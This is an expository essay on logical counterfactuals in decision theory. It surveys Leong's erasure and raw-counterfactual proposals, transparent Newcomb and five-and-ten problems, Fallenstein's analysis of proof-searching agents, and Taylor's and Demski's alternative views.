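He points out that such cases are common, since knowing that an agent maximises its payoff also fixes its choice whenever one option is best. In *Reference Post: Trivial Decision Theory Problem* (2020), he says that any problem with a perfectly defined universe and a perfectly defined agent is trivial in this sense, and describes two responses. On the Triviality Perspective, the agent should take the only action consistent with the description. He thinks evidential decision theory arguably fits this view, because it treats the agent's action like any other fact. On the Counterfactual Perspective, the question is about a set of worlds,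 one for each action, and the problem stops being trivial once somebody supplies them.

### Erasing the decision

Leong supplies them by erasure, which means deliberately dropping some known facts so that more than one action is consistent with what is left. For the transparent boxes, the procedure in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* has four steps:

1. Drop all information about what the agent will decide.
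2. Drop whatever reveals the decision, which here is the sight of the million.
3. List the agents that are still possible.
4. Compare their payoffs.

Agents that take one box see the million and receive it, while agents that take both see an empty box 2 and receive $1,000. Leong therefore endorses taking one box. He wants to forget specific information that doesn't affect the outcome, rather than add noise to the model of the agent.

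The comparison covers agents that see different things, so Leong also changes whose payoff counts. He uses the payoff of the agent at the end of the problem, whatever it saw, rather than that of the agent who sees the million. He calls this change natural, but a causal decision theorist would surely resist it, because an agent in front of a full box wants to know what to do with that box and may not care how well agents with empty boxes do.

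It becomes harder to decide how much to erase when there are later choices. In Leong's extended version, an agent that takes one box then chooses between $1,000 and $2,000, while an agent that takes both then chooses between $0 and $10 million. Including the contents of the boxes, the totals are:

| First choice | Later choice | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One box | $2,000 | $1,002,000 |
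| Both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | $10,000,000 | $10,001,000 |

If we erase everything about how the agent decides, each first choice has two possible totals, so we can't say how much taking one box would bring. If we keep the fact that the agent maximises its payoff, we know it will take the $2,000 or the $10 million at the later choices. But that fact also settles the first choice, which again leaves only one possible agent. We would have to ignore the fact that the agent is a maximiser at the first choice and use it at the later ones.

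Leong's solution is to merge the three choices into a single policy. Every policy has exactly one total, which we can work out without knowing that the agent is a maximiser, so we can safely erase that fact. The best policy is to take both boxes and then the $10 million.

With a perfect predictor, an agent that follows the best policy never sees the million. An agent that sees the million can infer that it doesn't follow that policy, and it will get at most $1,002,000.

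### Five-and-ten by forgetting

In the five-and-ten problem, it is the agent's knowledge of itself that reveals the choice, and reasoning from this knowledge is what led to the spurious proofs. Leong says that if the agent keeps the belief that it maximises utility, it can only take the $10 bill, so there is no decision to analyse. He has it forget everything about itself except that it takes the $5 bill with some probability p and the $10 bill with probability 1 − p. Each value of p describes a possible agent, whose expected payoff in dollars is

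5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p.

This is highest when p is 0, so the agent should take the $10 bill. Leong sees no downside to the forgetting, because the agent doesn't need to know whether it is a maximiser. He adds that the method works without epsilon exploration, in which an agent sometimes acts at random so that no option has probability zero. This is an advantage because exploring can harm the agent if a troll punishes random crossings.

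A commenter on a blog post by the philosopher Pruss (2026) makes a similar suggestion about the division by zero that arises when an agent is certain it won't take some action. In the commenter's example, the problem description already gives the probabilities conditional on that action as 1/4 and 3/4. The commenter suggests that the agent should assign the action probability zero only after working out what to do, and keep that zero out of the equations that determine the choice.

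Both suggestions rely on the description to specify what each action leads to. The $10 bill is clearly worth $10 to whoever takes it, but if another machine also ran the agent's program, someone would have to decide whether p described that machine too. The agent must also forget enough that what it still knows doesn't fix its choice. If it has seen a scan of its own brain from which its choice follows, it has to forget the scan as well.

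### Inputs that represent impossible situations

Erasure leaves a gap in the problem with transparent boxes. The predictor has to forecast what each agent would do on seeing a full box, but an agent that would take both boxes can never see one, so it isn't clear what she is forecasting.

Leong addressed this difficulty in an earlier post, *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, using a problem called Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent is stuck in the desert, and a driver will take it to town only if she predicts that it will pay her once it arrives. The agent loses 1,000,000 units of utility if it stays in the desert and 50 if it pays. Leong reports a consensus on LessWrong that the agent ought to pay. But it is hard to say what is wrong with an agent that never pays, because a perfect predictor would never drive it to town. Supposing that such an agent is in town leads to a contradiction, from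 which any conclusion follows by the principle of explosion.

He considers two ways around this. The first is to let the driver make rare mistakes. Suppose she draws a random number from 1 to 10,000, gives everyone a lift if it is 1, and otherwise predicts perfectly. Even if she draws 120, we can imagine that she had drawn 1, in which case the agent that never pays would have reached town. But an agent might reasonably want to treat a perfect predictor differently from a very slightly unreliable one. The second is to have the driver predict whether the agent could coherently be in town. Leong objects that everything follows from a contradiction, so all impossible situations look the same, and a commitment about how to act in one of them seems meaningless.

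His own solution is to separate a situation from the information that represents it. One part of the agent converts its observations into a number that labels a situation, and another part converts the number into an action. In the hitchhiker problem, the labels are:

- 1 for being in the desert before the driver decides
- 2 for being in town
- 3 for being left in the desert

If an agent that never pays receives the number 2, it returns "don't pay". A program can process the number whether or not the situation it stands for could arise, so there is no contradiction. The driver makes her forecast by finding the number that represents being in town, which is a consistent situation for an agent that pays, and working out how the agent in front of her would respond to it. If that agent never pays, she leaves it in the desert, where it loses 1,000,000. An agent that pays loses 50.

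We can write the problem with transparent boxes in the same way, by giving A() an input that represents what the agent sees:

```
def U():
    if A("full") == 1:
        view = "full"
        box2 = 1000000
    else:
        view = "empty"
        box2 = 0

    if A(view) == 1:
        return box2
    else:
        return 1000 + box2
```

The program again calls A() first for the prediction and then for the act, and it returns a payoff for every policy:

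| Boxes taken on seeing "full" | Boxes taken on seeing "empty" | What the agent sees | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | full | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | 2 | full | $1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1 | empty | $0 |
| 2 | 2 | empty | $1,000 |

When Leong introduces erasure, he says that the reward depends only on whether the agent ultimately takes one box or two. The third row is an exception, because this agent ends up taking one box and gets nothing. The payoff depends on the whole policy, and the best policies are still those in which the agent takes one box after seeing that it is full.

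Leong later realised that updateless decision theory (UDT) already uses something very similar. Under UDT, the agent chooses a map from inputs to outputs, and this map can include inputs that the agent could not receive without contradiction. He also found that Slepnev had discussed the problem many years earlier and pointed out that spurious counterfactuals can arise when the situation is inconsistent.

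In *Perfect Predictor*, Leong responds to doubts that perfect predictors are possible by suggesting that we imagine a predictor with access to the agent's source code and the input the agent will receive. A machine error or a hacker could still make the prediction wrong, but he considers the abstraction good enough.

He hoped to extend the device to questions such as "What if the 1000th digit of pi were even?", but he concedes that it gives few hints about how to answer them. Telling a program that the digit is even would show how the program responds to the claim, but not what else would be different if the claim were true.

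### Relaxing an assumption instead of erasing it

By November 2019, Leong had become dissatisfied with having to forget that the agent saw a full box. In *Transparent Newcomb’s Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, he lists three assumptions: the agent sees $1,000,000 in the box, the money is there only if the predictor expects the agent to take one box in this situation, and the predictor is perfect. These can't all be true if the agent takes both boxes, so we have to give up or weaken at least one to consider that case.

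Leong now weakens the first assumption to say that either the agent sees a full box or the predictor simulates how the agent would respond to one. This has almost the same effect as dropping the assumption, since we already knew that the predictor simulates the agent. But Leong finds it easier to argue that the problem stays the same if he weakens the assumption than if he drops it, and he thinks that talking about erasure made his counterfactuals harder to justify.

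One reader wrote a short Haskell program in response to show that taking both boxes is a consistent outcome, and asked which part Leong disputed. Leong didn't dispute the program, but replied that it needed more justification as a representation of the problem, because the usual statement is that you see a full box, not that either you or a simulation of you does. The reader then agreed that Leong was justifying an approach people already use.

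Leong says it is "a matter of social convention and not mathematics" that relaxing this assumption seems natural. But the advice depends on which assumption we relax. If we keep the visible million and give up the predictor's perfection instead, there is a consistent world in which the agent takes both boxes and the predictor has made a mistake. The agent then gets $1,001,000, compared with $1,000,000 for taking one box, so it should take both. A causal decision theorist would accept this repair. Someone who recommends taking one box needs a reason to prefer Leong's, and it doesn't seem to be enough that people usually read the problem his way.

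### Judging from outside and from within

Leong's procedures compare different agents, as an outside observer would. In *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems* (2020), he calls this the external view and contrasts it with the embedded view, in which an agent applies a decision theory to its own choice while knowing that it follows that theory. The agent uses the theory to evaluate its options. It can also infer, from the fact that it follows the theory, what it will probably do and how its clones will behave.

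The distinction matters in the story of the smoking lesion, which assumes that people with the lesion smoke more often than others. If everyone in the population is an evidential decision theorist and the options aren't tied, they all make the same choice. The assumption is then false, so the story is inconsistent for them, as Demski and others have pointed out. But an evaluator outside the story can still use evidential reasoning to judge a population that doesn't follow evidential decision theory. Similarly, an updateless agent always takes one box in Newcomb's problem, so it makes little sense for it to ask how it would have scored by taking two. An outside evaluator can still compare it with an agent that takes two.

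An agent that judges itself can erase less of what it knows than an outsider judging it can. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* says that an agent that wants to maximise utility should search only among possibilities in which it is a utility maximiser. With a $5 bill and a $10 bill, only one possibility remains. Leong's solution to the five-and-ten problem therefore seems to work by letting the agent consider itself as an outsider would, as one of many agents with different values of p.

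### The exchange with Demski

Demski objected in the comments on Leong's post that a problem need not be trivial just because its description determines what the agent does. He offered the motto that decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent. On this view, an agent should take one box when it sees a million because being that kind of agent lets it see the million. He says academic decision theorists tend to assume that the agent is already in front of the full box and to ignore how its decision affects whether it could be there. He faults causal decision theory because its followers can never get into this situation. For the same reason, he would credit evidential decision theory with keeping its followers out of the situation in the smoking story.

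His example in the other direction is a dinner. The predictor cooks the agent a meal, which she chooses from among those she predicts it will eat. If she serves something the agent dislikes, the agent can infer that it is going to eat it. Demski says that the agent should refuse such meals even so, because the predictor doesn't serve them to an agent that would refuse. (He adds that the problem should also specify what happens if the agent would refuse everything. She could then serve nothing.)

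Leong found it strange to speak of making an outcome inconsistent when it was inconsistent all along. He held that an agent can do this only by analogy, though a program's response to an input can literally rule out its ever being in the situation that the input represents. Demski replied that agents really do make situations impossible. It is literally true that an agent following the chicken rule would act differently if it proved what it was going to do, and that it never finds such a proof. He thought that talking about inputs was roughly right, but that an agent's own reasoning can also predict its action accurately.

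In the dinner problem, the two descriptions are equivalent. If a program returns "refuse" when its input is "pudding", the predictor never serves it pudding, and we can say this without supposing anything impossible. Demski's point about internal reasoning is harder to answer, because an agent that proves from its own source code that it will take the $5 bill hasn't received any input that we could vary. Leong acknowledges a tension between his two techniques and proposes combining them. He would first erase information until a map from inputs to outputs contains everything relevant about the agent.

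Leong also complained that Demski had no criterion for which inconsistent actions count as options. If a description fixes the world and the agent completely, every action but one is inconsistent with it, and nothing determines which of the others the agent could have chosen. Demski answered that a formal agent comes with a set of actions. For example, if the agent's output is either "true" or "false", it considers those two, and we needn't explain why it doesn't consider 2. If someone hands us a finished agent, we can look at a trace of its run to see which actions it considered. Demski thought the hard part was working out the consequences of actions the agent knows it won't take. Leong replied that an outside evaluator may fairly criticise an agent for overlooking an option, and that some agents use shortcuts instead of evaluating every action explicitly.

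Demski seems right about agents that somebody designs. Every proof-searching agent considered so far starts with a list of actions, and none of its problems come from the list. Leong's reply matters more for judging people, or programs that nobody wrote as decision procedures.

Leong thought his approach had an advantage here, because a criterion for what to erase would solve the problem of logical counterfactuals "for free". Demski compared this to saying that a theory of logical counterfactuals would solve decision theory for free. He thought forgetting had too many free parameters to reduce the problem much. Leong replied that deontology and virtue ethics also have many free parameters, and that one shouldn't expect more at such an early stage. He conceded, though, that "for free" was a slight exaggeration. Leong's own examples support Demski's objection. In the transparent-box problem,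 he decided by hand to drop the sight of the million and to count the payoffs of agents that see an empty box. In the extended version, he also decided to merge three choices into one.

Another commenter asked whether there was any way to work out what to forget other than analysis by hand. Leong said he hadn't spent much time on the question. He would be pleased even with a manual method if it unified most people's intuitions about these cases, because it would reveal the assumptions behind those intuitions and give critics something specific to argue against.

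The two also disagreed about what stating a problem formally achieves. Demski expected it to remove most questions of interpretation. Either the formalism itself would require us to forget something, which he found odd, or it would leave us with actions that really are impossible, which he preferred. Leong answered that choosing a formalism already means adopting an interpretation, which has to be defended, so both sides would still have philosophical work to do.

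By the end, they mostly disagreed about what to study first. Leong wants to start from a complete description of a world with an agent in it and find out what decision problem an outside observer should see there. Demski wants to start from such a problem and design an agent that can solve it while knowing its own source code. Leong fears that skipping the first stage would bring in unexamined assumptions. Demski thinks the first stage could also bring in bad assumptions, because decision theorists are part of the world they describe. He wants agents that behave well even where nobody can give a complete description, and he still felt that Leong's approach would not be "embedded enough".

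### Supposing what the agent doesn't yet know

One can limit an agent's suppositions to what it hasn't found out, instead of erasing what it knows. The forum post that requires a supposition to change only what depends on it proposes such a limit. Under this proposal, a supposition is valid for an agent if and only if it is consistent with what the agent explicitly knows, meaning roughly what the agent can state with negligible computation. For example, an agent that has never tried to factorise 3,871 may suppose that it is prime. If the agent later finds that 3,871 = 7 × 7 × 79, the supposition stops being valid. Similarly, an agent may suppose that f(x) = b while it is still computing f(x), but not once it knows the result.

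Like Leong's view, this criterion makes counterfactuals relative to knowledge, but it uses the knowledge an agent actually has, whereas erasure can involve an imagined state of knowledge. It also protects against explosion in a simple way, because the derivation of a $7 payoff depends on the fact that A() = 1, which an agent that is still deciding doesn't know. Since an agent mainly needs to compare its options before it decides, this protection may be enough in many ordinary cases.

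The criterion doesn't help with transparent boxes, though, because an agent that sees the million can infer its own choice in three short steps. The criterion allows the agent to suppose that it takes both boxes only if it hasn't made this inference. After any decision, the agent also can't ask whether another option would have been better, although an outside evaluator who doesn't know the result still can.

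The criterion also doesn't determine which conclusions an agent may draw from a valid supposition. In Eisenstat's counterexample to the conjecture about proof lengths, an agent that doesn't yet know it will take action 2 may suppose that it takes action 1, and the criterion doesn't stop it from reasoning backwards to a payoff of 0.

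## Whether one method justifies the other

As part of his case for raw counterfactuals, Leong describes proof-based methods in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* as tricks that let an agent behave as if it had forgotten something it still knows. The chicken rule keeps PA from proving which action the agent will take, so the agent is in much the same position as one that has erased this information. Leong considers proof-based FDT very effective for agents that reason about themselves, and he wants to rebuild it on raw counterfactuals, which would then explain why it works.

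This explanation succeeds only if the two methods give the same payoffs wherever both apply. The reason the guard against explosion works must also be that it makes the agent consider the same alternatives a theorist gets by replacing the function.

A method that meets both conditions is easy to design. A commenter on Jessica Taylor's post *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* (2020) asks whether the floor would have stayed dry if a vase had not broken. We could add "the vase did not break" to everything we know and reason in a way that tolerates the contradiction, or we could first delete the fact that the vase broke, along with whatever implies it, and then reason normally. The commenter points out that a program could accept the contradictory facts and make the deletions itself before reasoning normally. It would appear to tolerate contradictions, but all its answers would come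 from consistent descriptions. An agent with the chicken rule doesn't delete anything, so we have to check whether its proofs have the same effect.

### Why the payoffs often match

In the Newcomb program, both methods give $1,000 for taking both boxes because the proof of A() = 2 → U() = 1,000 doesn't use the source of A(). The proof therefore applies to any program we put at both calls, including a substitute A′() that returns 2. If PA proves only truths, the methods must agree whenever PA can prove a payoff without using the source of A().

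The two methods are less certain to agree if U() contains a scrambled copy of A(), because substitution then gives the same payoff as the proofs only if the theorist also finds and replaces the copy.

Fallenstein, Soares's co-author on the proof-based algorithm, describes "evil" problems in which this matters. For any agent A(), there is a world that rewards whoever acts differently from A() and punishes whoever acts the same. This world always punishes A() but rewards a very simple program that returns the other action, so a different agent in A()'s place would have done better. But if A() itself had returned the other action, the world would have compared that action with itself and punished A() anyway. Proof-based counterfactuals give this second answer. Substitution gives it only if the theorist also replaces the copy of A() that the world uses for comparison.

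### Worlds where a false proof exists

Fallenstein also used models of PA to work out which alternatives a proof-searching agent in effect considers. A model of PA is any collection of objects, with a zero and operations for adding one, addition and multiplication, that satisfies all the axioms. The ordinary numbers form the standard model. Nonstandard models contain the ordinary numbers plus elements larger than all of them.

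PA proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in every model of PA. Since PA can't prove its own consistency, there must be a model in which "PA is inconsistent" is true. In that model, some element fits the arithmetical description of a code for a proof of 0 = 1. This element isn't an ordinary number, so it doesn't code a finite proof. The model satisfies every axiom of PA and contains no contradiction, but the sentence "PA proves 0 = 1" is true in it even though PA doesn't prove 0 = 1.

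PA proves A() = a → U() = u exactly when U() returns u in every model of PA where A() returns a. We can think of these models as the agent's alternative worlds. The chicken rule ensures that every action occurs in at least one of them, because if an action occurred in none, PA would prove that the agent doesn't take it.

In the Newcomb program, the agent returns 1 in the standard model. It has the same source code in every other model, so we can work out when it returns 2:

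1. The two genuine conditionals have ordinary proofs, which exist in every model.
2. If a model also contained an apparent proof of another payoff for some action, it would contain an apparent proof that the agent doesn't take that action. (The two payoffs contradict each other.)
3. So if the chicken rule finds nothing to act on, the agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and returns 1.
4. The agent therefore returns 2 only where the model contains an apparent proof of A() ≠ 2, and the chicken rule makes the agent defy it.

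When the agent considers taking both boxes, it looks only at worlds where PA "proves" that it won't take them, and where it takes them for that reason. This does no harm here, because U() depends only on what A() returns. But in other problems, the payoff could also depend on what PA proves about the agent.

### A problem on which the methods disagree

Fallenstein constructs such a problem as a variant of five-and-ten. With payoffs in dollars, it runs:

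```
def U():
    if A() == 2:
        return 5
    elif PA proves "A() ≠ 1":
        return 0
    else:
        return 10
```

Action 1 brings $10 unless PA proves that the agent won't take it. If PA proves only truths, it can't prove this about an agent that does take action 1, so every such agent gets $10, including a program that returns 1 without any reasoning.

Now let A() be the algorithm that searches the outcomes from best to worst, which has no explicit chicken rule but the same protection. One can reason about it in PA:

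1. Suppose that PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 0.
2. Suppose also that the agent takes action 1.
3. The search looks for a proof of $10 and then for a proof of $5. It can always find the genuine proof that action 2 brings $5, so it returns 1 only if PA proves that action 1 brings $10 or $5.
4. PA then proves two different payoffs for action 1, and so proves A() ≠ 1.
5. U() therefore returns 0.

If PA proves the conditional A() = 1 → U() = 0, then the conditional is true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves the conditional. The agent takes action 2 and gets $5.

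The argument resembles the one that kept an agent from crossing the troll's bridge, but Fallenstein also explains where the false payoff comes from. The agent takes action 1 only in nonstandard models that contain an apparent proof that it doesn't. U() checks for this proof, so it returns 0 in all of those models.

PA doesn't refute A() = 1, so this isn't a spurious proof in the usual sense. PA proves exactly one payoff for each action, so the agent and outside observers have no sign that anything is wrong. Fallenstein contrasts this with a problem where action 1 is right if PA is consistent and action 2 is right otherwise. There PA proves no payoff for either action, and nobody would expect the agent to choose well. In the variant of five-and-ten, the agent acts optimally by its own conditionals and still gets half the payoff it could have had. Fallenstein's proof covers only agents that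 search in PA, but one can define an analogous problem for an agent with a stronger system.

Substitution gives $10 for action 1. The choice of f′, which usually matters, makes no difference here, because any program that returns 1 gets $10, since PA has no proof that it returns something else. The two methods therefore disagree on a case where both apply, and substitution seems to be right. Someone could object that substitution only shows what other agents would get. But no program could return 1 and get $0, so it is unclear what the agent's estimate of $0 describes.

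The models still give Leong's claim some support. Proof search starts from a false supposition, but in effect it surveys consistent worlds, as he thinks any sound method must. One could even treat PA as an imagined state of knowledge in which the agent keeps exactly what PA proves. This would be a kind of erasure with a definite rule for how much to erase, a rule that Leong's own procedure lacks.

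But this rule drops the fact that PA proves only truths, so the agent's alternative worlds keep its program and change what is true in arithmetic. A raw counterfactual does the reverse. The difference doesn't matter in the Newcomb program. When it does matter, the proofs don't work, and raw counterfactuals can at most show where the proof-based agent goes wrong, which is a weaker foundation than Leong had in mind.

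### Whether good inferences are enough

Even if the two methods always agreed, one could still ask why we should trust either. Barnett first hoped to find a paraconsistent logic that blocked the bad inferences, and was surprised that FDT's defenders wanted an account of what statements about impossible suppositions mean, but came to agree with them. A logic that allowed exactly the inferences that seem right would be ad hoc, because the only argument for it would be that it matched our intuitions. A theory of ideal decisions ought to have a better basis, and Barnett thinks this has to be an account of meaning that settles which of the statements are true. The search for a logic could still be useful, because a logic that worked would then need only an account of its meaning.

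Leong makes a similar demand in the comments on *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*. He accepts that we can make a paraconsistent logic behave as expected in any scenario, but says we need a separate reason to use it that way.

*Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*, by Kocurek and Jerzak, gives the kind of account Barnett asks for. It lets a supposition change the meaning of even logical words such as "not". But different interpretations gave different payoffs in the Newcomb program, so a supposition may have a meaning other than the one an agent needs.

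A reader of Barnett's argument rejects the demand. The reader argues that we want counterfactuals so that we can put a possible action into a model of the world and get back the expected result. Counterfactuals exist only in how we think about them, on this view, so a better theory of them has to lead to good outcomes but doesn't have to match anything outside our thinking. The reader adds that we can legitimately check such a theory against human judgement, since we have no other reasoning to check it with, and suspects that the best theory will depend strongly on the environment.

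This last point is a problem for the reader's proposal. A comment on *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* describes the same test in more detail. We imagine a set of possible worlds and notice that agents with certain notions of counterfactual do better in them. The comment acknowledges that we then have to decide which worlds to include. The evil problems show that the result depends heavily on this choice, because for every agent there is a world in which it does badly and a trivial program does well.

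Testing whether a notion of counterfactual produces good decisions also relies on one of the two methods, substitution. We run a world with an agent that uses the notion, then replace that agent with another and compare the results. Anyone who faults Fallenstein's agent for getting $5 where a simpler program gets $10 is already relying on such a comparison. Judging by results therefore supports substitution as a way of evaluating agents, though the agent itself could still use proofs or anything else that scores well.

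In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski uses an argument about sure losses from betting to conclude that evidential decision theory gives the correct counterfactuals. This standard is more precise and doesn't require a survey of worlds, but because of the troll bridge problem, he did not treat it as the whole answer.

One could also identify the conditional used in deliberation by its role in thought, as whatever relation between acts and outcomes people rely on when they choose. This defines the conditional without surveying possible worlds or listing valid inferences. But more than one relation may fit the definition. Fernandes, in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, separates the counterfactuals we use to control events from those we use to reason about evidence, and argues that accounts in the style of David Lewis run into problems because they use one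 relation for both purposes. In the troll bridge problem, too, a conditional that suits an observer misleads the agent. Causal and functional decision theorists also disagree about which relation people ought to rely on when they choose, and identifying the conditional by its role doesn't settle that disagreement.

### Denying that there are facts to find

Taylor doubts that logical counterfactuals are worth justifying. She imagines a robot that learns its source code, "A", and then takes action X. Later it simulates A and finds that A returns X. When it acted, the robot felt that it could have taken action Y instead. To keep believing this, it has to imagine a world where A returns Y. Taylor objects that nobody has given a good account of such worlds, and that in a sense nobody could, because reasoning about them far enough leads to a contradiction. She offers two other ways to understand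 the robot's situation.

The first, counterfactual nonrealism, holds that there are only the actions the robot takes and the observations it makes, and no fact about what would have happened if it had taken Y. While the robot is still deciding, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can consider material conditionals such as "if I take Y, the payoff is u" and choose the action with the best guaranteed result. Taylor says this is basically how proof-based agents work.

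Once the robot works out that A returns X, every conditional about Y becomes trivially true. *Sketch Validity Criterion for Logical Counterfactuals* likewise allows a supposition only until the agent learns that it is false. Taylor regards this as the view's main weakness, because agents who know different things accept different conditionals, so one agent has trouble judging whether another chose well. A commenter replies that this is hardly relativism, since the agent that knows more is more right. But the conditionals are trivial for the better-informed agent, so its extra knowledge doesn't help it judge the choice.

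If nonrealism is correct, raw counterfactuals can't justify proof search, because there are no facts for either method to get right. The agent also doesn't know its choice because it hasn't found out yet, not because it is acting as though it had forgotten. The chicken rule keeps it from finding out too early.

Leong and Demski both question the use of material conditionals here. Leong says proof-based agents use a "paraconsistent version" of them, because the agents' algorithms limit which conditionals count. Demski thinks a nonrealist should instead use conditional probabilities, treated as basic rather than defined as ratios of other probabilities. He claims such an agent could avoid both the five-and-ten problem and the troll.

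### Letting the source code depend on the policy

Taylor had been a nonrealist until shortly before she wrote the post, but she now prefers her second alternative, which she calls policy-dependent source code. She distinguishes an agent's policy from its source code, which is one particular way of implementing that policy. Her analysis of the robot runs:

1. The robot sees that its code is A, and it takes action X.
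2. Suppose that it had instead been disposed to take Y on seeing that its code is A.
3. It would then have had a different policy.
4. One program can't implement two policies, so its code would have been something else, say B.
5. The robot would therefore have seen B, and its action would have depended on how its policy responds to B.

The robot's mistake was to imagine acting differently while assuming it would still see the same thing. We can correct this without positing an incoherent world, but we have to drop the assumption that what an agent observes depends only on its earlier actions. The robot's entire policy determines its code, and therefore what the robot sees when it reads that code. The problem with transparent boxes has the same structure, because a different choice would have changed what the agent sees.

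This account also removes the need for a chicken rule. A spurious proof begins by showing that A returns X. But an agent that supposes it takes Y also supposes that it doesn't run A, so the proof doesn't apply to the supposed world.

Taylor's proposal is close to Leong's raw counterfactuals. One commenter suggests a simpler version, in which the robot's code is A′, a program identical to A except that it returns Y in this situation. Taylor replies that this is a specific form of her proposal, the one that changes the code as little as possible. She agrees with another commenter that her account doesn't determine which program B is. She says this often makes no difference, and sometimes there is a natural family of programs to choose from, but the problem remains. Leong's account of f′ has the same gap. Taylor also warns that inserting special cases into the code is often a "stupid" way to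 get a different action, and that a troll could punish it.

Her proposal carries the change further into the past than plain substitution does. If the robot's code had been B, its programmers would have written B, so something in the process that produced the code must have been different too. When Leong asks whether she traces the change all the way back, she says yes, to something like different initial conditions or different random events.

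Demski objects that such worlds may differ from ours in ways that have nothing to do with the decision. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between going left for $10 and going right for $5. It imagines many alternative selves, each with a built-in exception. After at least N turns, the Nth self goes right if it has done so at most 1/N of the time. Suppose a tenth of these selves live in worlds with far higher rewards than the real one. By about N = 10, there will be a self in such a world. Once the agent has gone left more than 90% of the time, that self's exception applies, and going right looks excellent. The agent then goes right until it has gone left less than 90% of the time, so it never learns to go left consistently. Demski admits that he is playing "fast and loose" with how such an agent might reason.

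Taylor answers that every account of the agent going right is strange in some way. Either going right maximises the agent's payoff, or the agent is maximising something else, or it isn't a maximiser at all. A logical counterfactual holds the agent's code fixed, so it must assume the first, which she considers the strangest of the three. Demski finds the proposal more plausible after this exchange but still expects it to fail on his example. His objection seems sound as long as the agent imports the other world's rewards along with the program. Moving only the program into the actual world would avoid the objection, but the proposal would then lose the feature that distinguished it from substitution, which is that the change also affects the past.

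Taylor concedes that her theory isn't fully worked out, but argues that it is more likely to succeed than a theory of logical counterfactuals because no contradiction rules it out. Leong's main argument for raw counterfactuals is the same. This argument shows only that such a theory is possible.

### Leong's change of mind

By September 2019, Leong no longer claimed that other kinds of counterfactual get their meaning from raw ones. He regarded raw counterfactuals as one especially useful model among several. He compares the question to the puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, whose owners gradually replace every plank. Nothing in the world determines whether it is still the same ship, so we can define "same ship" in whatever way is most useful. Counterfactuals are similar, he argues, because given the exact state of the universe, an agent can make only one decision. We construct any alternatives,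 and there is no objectively true definition to discover.

He still thinks raw counterfactuals answer a particularly common question, namely which states of the world are consistent with what we know. But he gives three reasons why we might want something else. Realistic agents partly choose their model of the world based on what they observe, so they don't start with a fixed list of possible states. We may want to allow for mistakes in our own logic. And it often isn't obvious whether a state is consistent, so it would be convenient to give every option a value, even the inconsistent ones, and pick the highest.

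An inconsistent option needs a value before we can do this. Leong suggests treating it as a data structure rather than a set of claims. His example is a list that records a mouse as alive and a cat as both alive and dead. If the entries are claims, they imply that the mouse is dead, because a contradiction implies everything (explosion). As data, the list still has only one entry for the mouse, "alive", and a rule could assign a value based on the consistent entries. Leong doesn't know why we should care which inconsistent data structure is best, and he suspects the reason may not always be that it stands in for a consistent situation. This leaves room for a method that doesn't rest on raw counterfactuals, although his original claim had ruled out such a method.

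One reader warned that calling counterfactuals constructed doesn't make every construction acceptable. Many people regard probabilities as subjective but still require them to be consistent with one another. A basic requirement for counterfactuals is that supposing the action you actually took should give the outcome that actually happened. Both methods meet it, because replacing f with itself changes nothing, and a sound proof about the action actually taken gives the true payoff. The requirement is reasonable, but it doesn't constrain counterfactuals about the options an agent rejects, which are the only ones in dispute.

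In *The Nature of Counterfactuals*, Leong argues that counterfactuals are an intrinsic part of how we make sense of the world, though evolution shaped us so that they have some basis in reality. He later concluded that we can understand counterfactuals only by using counterfactuals, and offered a $1,000 prize for the best post on the idea. He rejects Lewis's view that all possible worlds really exist, and infers that counterfactuals must be at least partly a human construction. If they are an unavoidable part of how we think, we can study them only from within that way of thinking. If they are a tool that we adopted because it works, we justify it by imagining that we had adopted other tools and how each would perform in various circumstances, and both steps use counterfactuals.

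Leong considers the objection that using a concept to justify itself is different from being unable to understand it in any other way. He replies that someone without the concept could follow rules for manipulating symbols but couldn't understand what they were doing. Even the instruction "if given this string, do that" seems to him to presuppose the concept. A commenter answers that any attempt to justify knowledge ends in a similar circle, not just attempts involving counterfactuals, and that we escape it in practice by asking what we want the knowledge for.

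*Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”*, which won the prize, argues that people made up counterfactuals but not causality. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and what happens to them depends on how the world works. Selection in a causal world therefore favours agents that use causal reasoning. This suggests a way out of Leong's circle, since the organisms and what happens to them are all actual. But the argument only explains why causal reasoning is common, not whether an agent should use it when it meets an accurate predictor for the first time.

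The circularity does not affect the calculation in the raw counterfactual approach. It is an ordinary fact that U′() returns 1,000, and anyone can check it by running the program. Leong uses counterfactual thinking when he explains why this fact should matter to an agent that runs A(), because his reason is that the agent could have been different. He had hoped that raw counterfactuals would explain why we should care about the results of proof search. If his later argument is right, we also need an explanation of why we should care about raw counterfactuals.
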